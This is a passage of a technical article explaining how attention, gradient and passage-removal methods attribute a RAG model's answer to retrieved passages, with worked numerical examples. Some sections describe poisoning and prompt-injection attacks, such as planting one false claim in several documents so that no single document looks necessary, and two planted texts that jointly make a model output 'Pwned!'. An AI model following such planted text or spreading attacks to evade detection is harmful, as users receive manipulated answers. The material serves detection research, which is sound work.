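# When attention, gradients and passage removal disagree about which passage shaped a language model's answer

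## What it means to ask which passage an answer came from

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step fetches passages from a document collection, and a language model receives them together with a question and writes an answer. Context attribution is the attempt to find out which of those passages led the model to that answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the problem under that name. It defines an attribution method as a function that takes a list of passages and returns one number for each, meant to express how important that passage was to the response. The researcher chooses whether a passage is a sentence, a fixed-length chunk or a whole document.

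Researchers have built many methods for identifying which passage an answer came from, and these methods often rank the same passages differently. The rankings differ partly because the methods are flawed and partly because people who ask where an answer came from can want to know several different things.

### One question and five passages

Suppose someone asks a model "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" and the search step supplies five passages:

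- The cabin passage: Abraham Lincoln was born on February 12, 1809, in a log cabin in Kentucky.
- The Darwin passage: Charles Darwin and Abraham Lincoln were born on the same day, February 12, 1809.
- The son passage: Lincoln's eldest son, Robert Todd Lincoln, was born on August 1, 1843.
- The tide passage, about how the moon raises tides.
- The bread passage, about how long sourdough should rise.

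The model answers, "Abraham Lincoln was born on February 12, 1809." Two passages state that date, one is on topic but gives a different date, and two are irrelevant.

To score the passages, a researcher needs some access to what the model computes. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers that update them. Each layer contains several attention heads. When the model is about to produce a token, every head distributes a total weight of one over the tokens so far and carries information from those positions in proportion to their weights. One head might put 0.4 of its weight on "1809" in the cabin passage and spread the rest over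 other tokens. After the last layer, the model produces a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens r₁, r₂ and so on:

p(answer | passages, question) = p(r₁ | passages, question) × p(r₂ | passages, question, r₁) × …

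Most of the Lincoln answer repeats the question, so a researcher will usually care only about the date. Cohen-Wang and colleagues allow for this by computing the probability of a selected stretch of the answer while holding the earlier words fixed. The researcher can also use this method to measure how probable "February 12, 1809" remains when the passages change but the answer stays the same.

A gradient is a slope, which here measures how fast the probability or logit of "1809" would change if the numbers in a token's embedding changed very slightly. A steep slope means the output is sensitive to that token, at least to tiny changes.

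The scores fall into three families. An attention score adds up the weight the model's heads place on a passage's tokens. A gradient score measures how fast the answer's probability or logit changes with small changes to the passage's token embeddings. A perturbation score measures how the output changes when the researcher removes a passage, masks it or presents it alone.

Attention, gradients and passage removal could each rank a different passage first, even if all three are computed correctly. The son passage contains "Lincoln", "born" and a date, so many attention heads may place weight on it while the model identifies whose birthday it is, even if little of the information they carry forward affects the answer. The gradient may be steepest at the tokens of the Darwin passage. And removing the cabin passage, which states the fact most directly, may lower the answer's probability slightly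 more than removing any other.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the wider field of scoring a model's inputs in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and argue that asking which of two conflicting methods is correct is usually ill-posed. The methods rest on different assumptions, for instance about what it means for an input to be absent, so they compute different things. That seems right until someone says what the score is for. If a researcher wants to know whether the model would still have answered 1809 without the cabin passage, that question has a factual answer, which a method can get wrong.

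### Four questions about the model

The table below gives made-up but realistic probabilities for the year 1809 under different sets of passages. The last column replaces Lincoln, in the question and in every passage, with Abel Corwin, an invented person the model can't have learned about in training.

| Passages supplied | Lincoln | Corwin |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| All but the cabin passage | 0.96 | 0.90 |
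| All but the Darwin passage | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| All but the cabin and Darwin passages | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| The cabin passage alone | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| The Darwin passage alone | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| None | 0.95 | 0.01 |

**Was the passage necessary?** A passage is necessary if the model would not have given this output without it. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on whole answers by withholding one piece of supplied information and sampling four new answers. If the original answer matched what that piece said, and at most one of the new answers does, the piece counts as influential. Three or more matches among the new answers make it non-influential, and two leave the case unscored. By this standard, neither the cabin passage nor the Darwin passage is necessary, even for Corwin, because either one is enough without the other. Only the pair is necessary. Someone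 who removes passages one at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that Corwin's birth date came from none of them.

**Was the passage sufficient?** A sufficient passage is one that alone leads the model to give this output. For Corwin, the cabin and Darwin passages both qualify. For Lincoln, the bread passage would probably qualify too, since the model gives the right date with no passages. A sufficiency test therefore needs a comparison with the empty context. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) include this comparison in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They measure how much accuracy a model gains from its full context, then what share of that gain remains when the model sees only the top-scored passages, and what share is lost when only those passages are removed. Either share can be high while the other is low. Overlapping passages are sufficient without being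 necessary. But if one passage says that Corwin founded a certain mill and another gives his birth date, the model needs both to answer when the mill's founder was born, so each is necessary and neither is sufficient.

**How much did each passage contribute?** Credit is usually divided using the Shapley value, which is a passage's added effect on the output, averaged over all the orders in which the passages could be added. In the Corwin example, whichever of the two dated passages is added first accounts for nearly all of the probability and the other adds almost nothing, so each gets about half the credit. That is a sensible division, but it does not mean the answer would be half as likely if one of them were removed.

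The averaging also doesn't determine which quantity is divided among the sources. *MaxShapley* (2025) applies it to search engines that write answers, where sources both overlap and complement one another. A second language model rates how well each source supports each key point of the answer, and the method divides up those ratings. The resulting Shapley values measure each source's support for the answer rather than its effect on the model that wrote it.

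**Did the content originate in a passage at all?** Lincoln's birthday appears all over the web, so it is very likely in the model's parametric memory, the knowledge stored in its weights. Trinh and colleagues distinguish between whether a passage's text contributed to the answer and whether the knowledge in it did. Their example is a documentation snippet that correctly states that a command works in version 1 of the pandas software library. If that fact was already stored in the model's weights, removing the snippet changes nothing, and its score falls close to zero, as an irrelevant passage's would.

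Trinh and colleagues treat the low score as a failure of the method. Zhou and colleagues would call the score correct and label the same snippet non-influential, since the model would have given the same answer without it. I think both verdicts make sense for different purposes, and the disagreement is about what the score should measure. A score near zero is correct if it measures whether the passage was necessary. Trinh and colleagues want the score to also reflect whether a passage contains the knowledge needed for the correct answer, and removal alone can't measure that.

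The 0.95 in the table's bottom row shows that the model could have produced Lincoln's date from memory, but not that it did so when the passages were there to copy from. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and say that their test measures dependence and doesn't settle what the model relied on internally.

### Whether a passage supports the answer

All four questions are about the model. Whether the passage supports the answer is a similar-sounding fifth question, but it isn't about the model, and a reader can answer it just by reading the passage. For example, the cabin passage supports "February 12, 1809" and the tide passage doesn't.

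Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named the two kinds of inquiry in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution looks for sources that support a statement by containing it word for word, paraphrasing it or logically implying it. Contributive attribution looks for sources that caused the model to produce the statement. Worledge and colleagues had training data in mind for the contributive kind, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues later extended the term to supplied passages. Unlike contribution, corroboration does not depend on which model wrote the statement.

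Support can therefore be checked from outside the model. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results into 98,020 separate claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. They found 11.0% of the claims unsupported, without having access to the model behind the summaries. Their comparison doesn't show which pages shaped the other 89%.

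The word "sufficient" can cause confusion here, because researchers who study support also speak of sufficient evidence. *SURE-RAG* (2026) examines whether the retrieved passages suffice to justify an answer, and notes that a passage can mention the right entity without establishing the required relation. The son passage does this, so it is insufficient evidence for any claim about Abraham Lincoln's birthday, but it might still be enough to make a model answer "August 1, 1843". If that happened, a search for corroboration would find no passage that supports the answer, while a contributive method that worked would identify the son passage.

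### Faithfulness and plausibility

A reader will probably find a ranking with the cabin passage on top convincing. That is evidence of its plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately the scores reflect what the model used. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws this distinction and argues that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could already see how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. The paper also warns against scoring explanations by how much they help users. In its example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights reflect nothing about how the model works.

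So a ranking that puts the son passage first may look absurd and still be faithful, if the model relied on that passage. Hand-made labels of the "relevant" passage therefore test the wrong property. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, and they recommend asking how faithful a method is, and on which tasks and inputs. Researchers still lack an agreed way to measure faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open validation problem because every available test is a proxy with its own assumptions.

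Asking the model which passage shaped its answer is not a reliable way to settle the disagreement. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B a set of documents for each of 200 questions and prompted it to name the one whose removal would change its decision most. The model picked the correct document, as determined by removing them, on only 26% of questions. Zhou and colleagues took answers that followed a user's suggestion and tested whether eleven newer models could report if the suggestion had made the difference. The best model's balanced accuracy was 0.66, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

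### What the answer is for

Which question to ask depends on the purpose. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) lists crediting sources, pruning the context and detecting some poisoning attacks, in which someone slips text into a document to control the model's answer. Crediting sources requires knowing how much each passage contributed. Pruning requires knowing whether the answer needs a passage, but testing passages one at a time can mislead. The cabin and Darwin passages each look dispensable, yet a system that dropped both would lose Corwin's birthday. Similarly, an attack is harder to detect if the same false claim is planted in two documents, because neither looks necessary to the answer.

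*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. A model may instead answer from memory and attach a document that happens to agree. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) observes that the common automated checks, which compare the source with the finished text, test only for support. That may be enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the claim is true, but someone auditing the system also needs evidence that the document affected the statement.

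Attribution also matters for studying why irrelevant text misleads models. Search results usually include some irrelevant text, and the harm it does depends on how it relates to the question. *MUDDLE* (2026) cites earlier work in which some off-topic documents even helped. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) measured the harm for each passage. They gave a model one irrelevant passage and told it to decline if the passage held no answer. They defined the passage's distracting effect as the probability that the model would fail to decline. When they placed strongly distracting passages beside a correct one, accuracy fell by 6 to 11 percentage points across seven models. Passages like the one about Lincoln's son, on a related topic but without the answer, were the least distracting of the four kinds they generated.

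Passages that mentioned a wrong answer while casting doubt on it did more harm. In one example, the model Falcon-3-3B was asked which film features the song "On the Road Again". One passage pointed to the right film, *Honeysuckle Rose*, and another described *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception. The model answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. When the researchers replaced the misconception passage with a weakly distracting one, it answered correctly. No passage in the first prompt supported the wrong answer, so the passage responsible could be found only by examining the model's behaviour, not by checking for support.

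## Scoring passages from attention weights and gradients

A researcher who has the model's weights can score passages without removing any passage from the prompt. Running the model once over the prompt and the finished answer gives every attention weight, and working backwards through the same computation gives the gradients. Both methods score tokens, so the researcher must then combine the token scores into passage scores. Each step involves choices that can change which passage ranks first.

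### The plain attention average

The simplest attention score averages over everything. Suppose the model has L layers with H heads each, the answer has T tokens, and w(l, h, i, j) is the weight that head h in layer l places on passage token i while processing answer token j. The average for token i is

a(i) = 1/(L × H × T) × Σ w(l, h, i, j), summed over all layers, heads and answer tokens

and a passage of n tokens gets the score

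S = 1/n × Σ a(i), summed over the passage's tokens.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) starts from this average and modifies it. One weakness of the average is that it counts every head equally. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so a head that puts 0.8 of its weight on "1809" in the cabin passage adds less than 0.001 to that token's average.

Another weakness is that a token's position soon holds information from other tokens as well. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes explain that each layer mixes information between positions. If the Darwin passage comes after the cabin passage, the position of its "1809" may already carry information from the cabin passage, yet any attention weight placed there counts towards the Darwin passage. Attention rollout tries to correct for this by multiplying the layers' weights together. This traces paths through several layers but treats the mixing as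 linear.

Attention weights are also unavailable for closed models. Wang and colleagues worked around this by giving answers from models such as GPT-5 to Llama-3.1-8B and reading Llama's attention. That may be good enough to find an injected instruction, but the scores describe how Llama processes the text rather than how GPT-5 processed it.

### Choosing heads, or learning how much each one counts

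One alternative is to use a single well-chosen head. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, chose one by experiment. They generated short contexts for factual questions and changed the answers, for instance by placing the Space Needle in New York, so that a model giving the changed answer must have taken it from the context. They then ran the model on this prompt and on a corrupted version, copied one head's output from the corrupted run into the normal run, and measured how far the answer's probability fell. Replacing the outputs of about ten heads at once removed nearly all of that probability. One of the important heads concentrated its weight on the words containing the answer, so they used its weights as the attribution score. Other heads spread their weight widely or put it on the wrong text.

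The method suits answers that the model copies from the context. But Basu and colleagues also found that these heads attended strongly to the answer in the context even when the model answered from memory. A peak on "1809" in the cabin passage could therefore look much the same whether the model copied Lincoln's birthday or remembered it.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, keep all the heads and learn how much each should count. Their method, AT2, gives every head a coefficient θ(l, h) and scores a passage as

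S = Σ θ(l, h) × A(l, h), summed over all layers and heads

where A(l, h) is the total weight that the head puts on the passage's tokens, averaged over the answer's tokens. To find the coefficients, they took 2,000 training examples and masked a random selection of the sources in each, 32 times over, with each source having a one-in-two chance of being masked. That took about 64,000 runs of the model. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining sources tracked the log-odds of the original answer as closely as possible. (The log-odds is the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) After that, scoring a new answer takes less time than one run of the model.

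AT2 needs only attention weights to score a new answer, but its score predicts the effect of removing a passage, because its coefficients were fitted to removal data. If AT2 and passage removal agree on the top passage, this is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated methods. AT2 also predicts the effect of removing a passage when about half of the other sources are missing, as they were in its training runs, rather than the leave-one-out effect. Under those conditions the cabin passage matters to the answer about Corwin's birth year, because the Darwin passage is often absent.

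It is unclear how well the coefficients transfer between tasks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that coefficients learned from a general instruction dataset worked about as well as those learned from the target task. Wang and colleagues suspect that the useful heads differ between tasks. They could both be right, since the first group tested ordinary question answering and summarisation, while the second tested planted instructions and false claims.

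### Weight that gathers on punctuation

An attention sink is a token that receives far more weight than its content would explain. A common explanation, described in *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is that a head's weights must sum to one, so the head must assign weight to some token even when the text contains nothing relevant to it. In LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads.

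The first token of a prompt rarely belongs to a passage, so this sink mostly lowers every passage's score. Sinks inside the passages are a bigger problem. Su and colleagues list delimiters among them, and *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that boundary tokens receive 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention per occurrence as content tokens. A passage written in short sentences might receive more attention because it has more full stops.

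Researchers disagree about what to do with these tokens. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) recommends filtering out the sinks in the translation model NLLB-200, such as language tags and punctuation marks. AttnTrace instead averages the weights of only the K most attended tokens in each passage, with K set to 5 by default, and discards the rest as noise. Wang and colleagues chose this method because they noticed that the weight within a passage tends to concentrate on a few tokens, including full stops, and they suspect that the model gathers a sentence's information there.

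Some evidence supports their guess. When they planted ten documents making the same false claim, the key vectors (lists of numbers that help determine how much weight each token receives) of the documents' final tokens clustered together, apart from those of ordinary documents. If the final tokens carried only punctuation, their key vectors shouldn't cluster this way. But the planted documents came from the same attack method, so similar wording could also partly explain the cluster.

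### Weight that repeated claims divide

Repetition causes a different problem, which Wang and colleagues call attention dispersion. Suppose a head puts 0.15 of its weight on Corwin's birth year in the cabin passage, 0.15 on the same year in the Darwin passage and 0.20 on the date in the son passage. The repeated year receives 0.30 in total, but the son passage ranks first.

Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the largest weight that any one such token can receive. A head sets its weights by comparing a query vector q, which belongs to the position doing the reading, with the key vector of every token. Let m be the number of tokens that could lead the model to the answer, d the length of the vectors, and λ the largest variance of the m key vectors in any direction. Then

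largest weight ≤ 1 / (1 + (m − 1) × exp(−‖q‖ × √(2mλ/d)))

where ‖q‖ is the length of q. The reason is that every weight is a fraction. Its numerator grows with the match between the query and that token's key, and its denominator adds up the same quantity for all tokens. Another token with a similar key enlarges the denominator by about as much as the first one did, so each token's share shrinks. If the keys are identical, λ is zero and the limit is 1/m: at most 0.5 each for two tokens, and 0.1 each for ten.

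Similar keys give a looser limit. For m tokens, an intermediate step in the proof gives a limit of 1/(1 + (m − 1)e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the largest gap between the tokens' match scores. With a gap of 1, the limit falls from 0.73 for two tokens to 0.23 for ten.

However, m also appears inside the exponential in the full formula, so if λ stays fixed above zero while m grows, the limit eventually rises back towards one, where it rules nothing out. The theorem therefore explains dispersion among near-copies better than among passages that make the same point in different ways. Wang and colleagues also tested the effect directly by replacing clean passages with planted ones, which kept the prompt the same length. The average largest weight on a planted token fell steadily as the number of planted passages rose.

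AttnTrace addresses this by scoring passages in random subsets. It draws 30 subsets, each containing 40% of the passages, computes the top-K average for every passage in each subset, and averages the results. With the five Corwin passages, each subset holds two. When a subset includes the cabin passage, the other is the Darwin passage only a quarter of the time, so the cabin passage usually doesn't share attention with it. AttnTrace therefore also removes passages, and much of the attention it measures is in prompts that the model never answered.

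The published formula is slightly flawed because it divides each passage's total by all 30 subsets, including those without the passage. A passage appears in 12 subsets on average, but one could easily appear in 9 by chance and another in 15. The second would then score two-thirds higher for the same attention per appearance. Dividing by the number of subsets that contain the passage would fix this.

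### Three gradient scores

Let f be the output the researcher cares about, such as the logit of "1809", and let xᵢ be the embedding of passage token i. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is a list of slopes, one for each number in the embedding. There are three common ways to turn it into a single score:

- Gradient norm: ‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖. This is the overall size of the list, either the sum of the absolute slopes (the L1 norm) or the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm).
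- Input times gradient: xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Multiply each number in the embedding by its slope and add up the results. This estimates how much f would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slopes stayed constant.
- Integrated gradients: (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα. Here x′ is a baseline input that is meant to carry no information. The method averages the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the real input, then multiplies them by the distance travelled.

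The slopes may not stay constant, which causes a problem called saturation. Suppose the logit of "1809" rises by 5 over the first fifth of the path from a blank cabin passage to the real one, then stays flat. The son passage raises it by 0.5 at a steady rate. At the real input, the cabin passage's slope is zero and the son passage's is 0.5, so the gradient norm and input times gradient both favour the son passage. Integrated gradients includes the early rise, so it gives the cabin passage 5 and the son passage 0.5.

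It does so only if it takes enough steps, because in practice researchers replace the integral with an average over a limited number of points. Two points, at a quarter and three-quarters of the way, would both miss the climb and give the cabin passage a score of zero. With twenty evenly spaced points, four land on the climb and the score is correct. Researchers can check whether they used enough points because the exact scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In the example they should total 5.5, so a total of 0.5 would show that two points were too few.

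*GrAInS* (2025) compared several gradient methods for choosing influential tokens and found integrated gradients the most reliable. The method usually takes roughly 50 to 300 runs of the model, according to Bau Lab, though Walker and Ewetz (2025) use 20 steps in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*.

Completeness does not guarantee that the baseline makes sense. Bau Lab lists zero embeddings, padding tokens, average embeddings and random text as possible baselines, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains why no option is obviously right. A model trained to fill in masked tokens learns to treat the mask as missing information, so the mask is a natural baseline. Most language models are trained to predict the next token, and never learn to treat a zero embedding or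 a padding token that way. Walker and Ewetz use the token that marks the end of a text, but that token has its own meaning.

### Lost signs and noise

A norm is never negative, so it can't show whether a passage made the answer more or less likely. If the son passage makes the model favour 1843, small changes to that passage may strongly affect the probability of 1809. The passage then gets a high gradient norm even though it made the model's answer less likely. Input times gradient and integrated gradients can give such a passage a negative score.

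Some researchers instead average the slopes across the embedding, one of the options that *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares. The sign of this average isn't very useful, because the average shows what would happen if every number in the embedding rose by the same amount, which has little to do with whether the passage is there. Later processing can also discard the sign. Walker and Ewetz, for example, set negative scores to zero because they made the calculations unstable.

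Gradients are also noisy, particularly in long prompts. *TracLLM* (2025) describes a passage score that adds up the L1 norms of the gradients for the passage's tokens. Because norms are never negative, small, meaningless gradients add up instead of cancelling out, and a few hundred irrelevant tokens can outweigh the handful that matter. One remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over several copies of the input, each with random noise added. Integrated gradients can take too much memory on long prompts. *Revisiting Long-context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective* (2025) rejected a version of the method for this reason and used the L2 norm of the embedding gradients instead.

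*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that noise can build up when a method combines scores across the many tokens of a long answer. The combined score also depends on the choice of f. The gradient of a token's log-probability equals the gradient of its log-odds multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If "1809" has a probability of 0.94, its multiplier is 0.06, while an uncertain opening word with a probability of 0.60 has a multiplier of 0.40. Adding up log-probability gradients over the whole answer may therefore reveal more about what shaped the wording than about where the date came from. Scoring only the date keeps the other words' gradients out of the sum.

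Attention and gradient scores usually leave out influence that passes through the answer. For example, answering when the mill's founder was born requires two passages. The model might write, "The founder was Abel Corwin, who was born in 1809." When it reaches the year, the model can read Corwin's name from its own sentence, so the mill passage may get little credit. To address this, Walker and Ewetz also score how much each generated token depends on earlier ones, then pass credit back along those links to the prompt. This should matter most when a model writes out long reasoning before it answers.

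### MIRAGE, a gradient method for retrieved passages

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIRAGE, a gradient method designed specifically for retrieved passages. MIRAGE first identifies which parts of the answer depended on the passages. For each answer token, it compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the passages, keeping the earlier words of the answer fixed. It measures the difference by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they diverge. In the version that needs no human labels, MIRAGE keeps the tokens whose divergence is at least one standard deviation above the average for that answer. Corwin's "1809" should easily qualify, but Lincoln's probably wouldn't, because the model gives it almost as high a probability without any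 passages.

For each token it keeps, MIRAGE finds the token that the model would have chosen without the passages. If that were "1850" for Corwin, the score of passage token i would be

a(i) = ‖∂[p(1809) − p(1850)]/∂xᵢ‖

using the L2 norm, with both probabilities computed while the passages are present. This contrast focuses the score on text that affects the choice between the two years. It doesn't restore the sign, though, so a passage that favours 1850 could score highly as well.

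Finally, MIRAGE keeps only the three highest-scoring passage tokens, or the top 5%, and cites every passage that contains one. This gives each sentence an unranked set of citations, so a researcher comparing MIRAGE with other methods has to add a ranking rule, such as the sum of each passage's remaining token scores. The whole procedure takes two forward runs and one backward run for every answer token it keeps.

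On 1,144 test examples in five languages, the best version of MIRAGE agreed with human labels 86.7% of the time on average. But the annotators judged whether a passage supported the answer, so this result mainly reflects plausibility rather than whether the passage shaped the answer. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrote that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms, but the retrieved passage said the code stops the siren after an accidental alarm. The model's own citation and an automated support checker both pointed to that passage, while MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count this as a success because the passage doesn't support the claim. However, the passage may well have prompted the sentence, in which case a contributive method should have cited it.

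### From token scores to passage scores

Two researchers can start from identical token scores and rank the passages differently. In the made-up example below, four tokens of the cabin sentence score 0.10 each and its other 16 score 0.01 each. Every token scores 0.02 in the son passage and 0.01 in the tide passage. In the second row, the cabin sentence is part of a longer page whose other tokens all score 0.01.

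| Passage | Tokens | Sum | Average | Average of top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin sentence alone | 20 | 0.56 | 0.028 | 0.082 |
| Cabin sentence in a longer page | 200 | 2.36 | 0.012 | 0.082 |
| Son passage | 20 | 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Tide passage | 100 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

When the cabin sentence stands alone, summing puts the tide passage first, because a hundred negligible scores add up to more than four substantial ones. Averaging puts the cabin sentence first, but it has the opposite bias, against long passages. When the cabin sentence is part of a longer page, the son passage overtakes it, although the scores of the sentence's own tokens haven't changed. The average of the top five tokens ranks the cabin text first in both cases, but it could undervalue a passage whose influence is spread over many tokens.

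Published methods differ in how they combine token scores into a passage score. AT2 sums attention over a passage's tokens, while the plain baseline in AttnTrace averages it. TracLLM sums gradient norms, and Walker and Ewetz average token scores within sentences. Summing makes most sense for integrated gradients, since completeness means the sums for all parts of the input add up to the total change in the output. Summing norms is riskier because noise accumulates.

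How much the method of combining token scores matters depends on the material. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) scored the worked examples in a prompt and found the same overall trends whether it summed the token scores or took the largest. Retrieved passages can vary much more in length than those examples. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found a large effect in a related task, tracing an output to the training documents behind it. In one test, scoring every token recovered 1% of the right documents. Keeping only each document's top ten tokens raised that to 30%, and then replacing the usual training loss with log-odds raised it to 100%.

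A researcher should combine attention and gradient token scores into passage scores in the same way before concluding that the two methods disagree about the model. If the passage rankings then match, they differed before only because the two ways of combining scores treated passage length differently.

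## Scoring passages by removing them

A researcher who removes a passage and runs the model again gets a score for the whole passage, with no token scores to combine. The researcher needs only the probability of the original answer, not the model's attention weights or gradients. The drawback is that every new set of passages takes another run of the model.

Let v(S) be the probability of the original answer when the model is given only the passages in the set S. Most perturbation scores combine values of v and differ mainly in which sets they use.

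### Leave-one-out and single-passage scores

Leave-one-out measures how far the probability falls when one passage goes and all the others stay:

leave-one-out(i) = v(all passages) − v(all passages except i)

Scoring n passages this way takes n + 1 runs, one with all the passages and one for each removal. The single-passage score instead uses passage i as the only context, which takes n runs. One more run with no passages gives v(none), and subtracting it turns the score into a gain.

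Suppose a model answers from three passages. A and B both state the answer, while C gives only a weak hint.

| Passages supplied | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| A | 0.90 |
| B | 0.80 |
| C | 0.15 |
| A and B | 0.90 |
| A and C | 0.92 |
| B and C | 0.86 |
| A, B and C | 0.95 |

The leave-one-out scores are 0.95 − 0.86 = 0.09 for A, 0.95 − 0.92 = 0.03 for B and 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 for C. The single-passage gains are 0.85 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.10 for C. Leave-one-out ranks C above B, even though B alone raises the probability to 0.80 and C alone raises it only to 0.15. B scores low because A already contains the information in B, while C's hint adds at least a little new information.

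Repetition is common in real documents. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined questions about long documents that mix text with charts and tables. In their main sample from one benchmark, 19.5% of questions relied on a fact that also appeared outside the place the benchmark's annotators had marked. They then took questions of this kind that a model had answered correctly. When they masked only the marked place, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct, depending on the model. When they masked every copy they knew of, only 20% to 53% stayed correct. Each model was tested on only 25 to 32 questions, but the gap was at least 40 percentage points for all four.

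Yuan and colleagues conclude that masking a fact in one place tests whether that place is necessary, while masking every copy tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither test shows which copy the model read.

### Shapley values

A researcher can compute the Shapley value's average over orders by summing over the sets S that don't contain passage i, where |S| is the number of passages in S:

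Shapley(i) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the passages in S come before i. Three passages have six orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| A, C, B | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| B, A, C | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| B, C, A | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| C, A, B | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
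| C, B, A | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.458 | 0.378 | 0.063 |

A passage added first contributes its single-passage gain, and one added last contributes its leave-one-out score. The Shapley value averages these with the contributions from the positions in between, so B gets substantial credit even though it overlaps with A. The three values add up to 0.90, the total rise from 0.05 to 0.95.

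Exact Shapley values need v for every possible set, which takes 2ⁿ runs, or 32 for five passages and more than a million for twenty. The usual shortcut is to sample orders at random, which takes about e × n runs for e orders.

Another shortcut, Kernel SHAP, runs the model on a sample of the possible sets of passages and estimates the Shapley values by weighted regression. For n passages, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, use 10n runs or 2ⁿ, whichever is smaller, so they test every set when there are five passages or fewer. To make the estimates more stable, they choose sets in complementary pairs, refit the regression on many subsamples of the runs they already have, and average the results.

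*MaxShapley* avoids the problem by dividing a simpler quantity. For each key point in the answer, the value of a set of sources is the support score of its best member. If A, B and C support a key point at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, all three share the first 0.1 equally, A and B split the next 0.7, and A keeps the last 0.1. This gives exact Shapley values of about 0.483, 0.383 and 0.033 with no further model calls. Scoring m sources against n key points takes m × n calls to the judging model, or only m or n if each call rates several pairs. However, because only the best member counts, the method can't represent two sources that support a key point only in combination.

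### Passages that work only together

*TracLLM* illustrates joint causes with the question of whether Alice or Charlie is taller. One passage says Alice is taller than Bob, and another says Bob is taller than Charlie. Suppose the probability of the answer "Alice is taller than Charlie" is 0.10 with no passages, 0.12 with only the Alice passage, 0.14 with only the Charlie passage and 0.95 with both.

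The single-passage gains are 0.02 for the Alice passage and 0.04 for the Charlie passage, so scoring each passage alone misses both. A third passage that merely calls Alice unusually tall could easily outrank them. Leave-one-out gives the Alice passage 0.81 and the Charlie passage 0.83, because removing either breaks the chain of reasoning. Their Shapley values are 0.415 and 0.435, respectively.

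An attacker can exploit this. In another of the paper's examples, an attack works only when two planted texts are both present. One says that Bob's favourite phrase is "Pwned!" and the other tells the model to output Bob's favourite phrase.

According to the paper, the ordinary Shapley average is too low in such cases, because a passage contributes almost nothing in the orders where its partner hasn't been added yet. The paper's method therefore averages only about the largest 20% of the effects. In the three-passage example, this keeps roughly the largest of each passage's six effects, so A, B and C score 0.85, 0.75 and 0.10, the same as their single-passage gains. In the height example, the scores are 0.81 and 0.83, the same as leave-one-out. Because the method can match either measure, it is useful for finding the passages responsible for an answer. But the scores for A, B and C add up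 to 1.70 instead of 0.90, so they no longer divide the credit.

### A linear model fitted to random removals

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues proposed alongside their definition of context attribution, predicts the effect of removals from a small sample. It has three steps:

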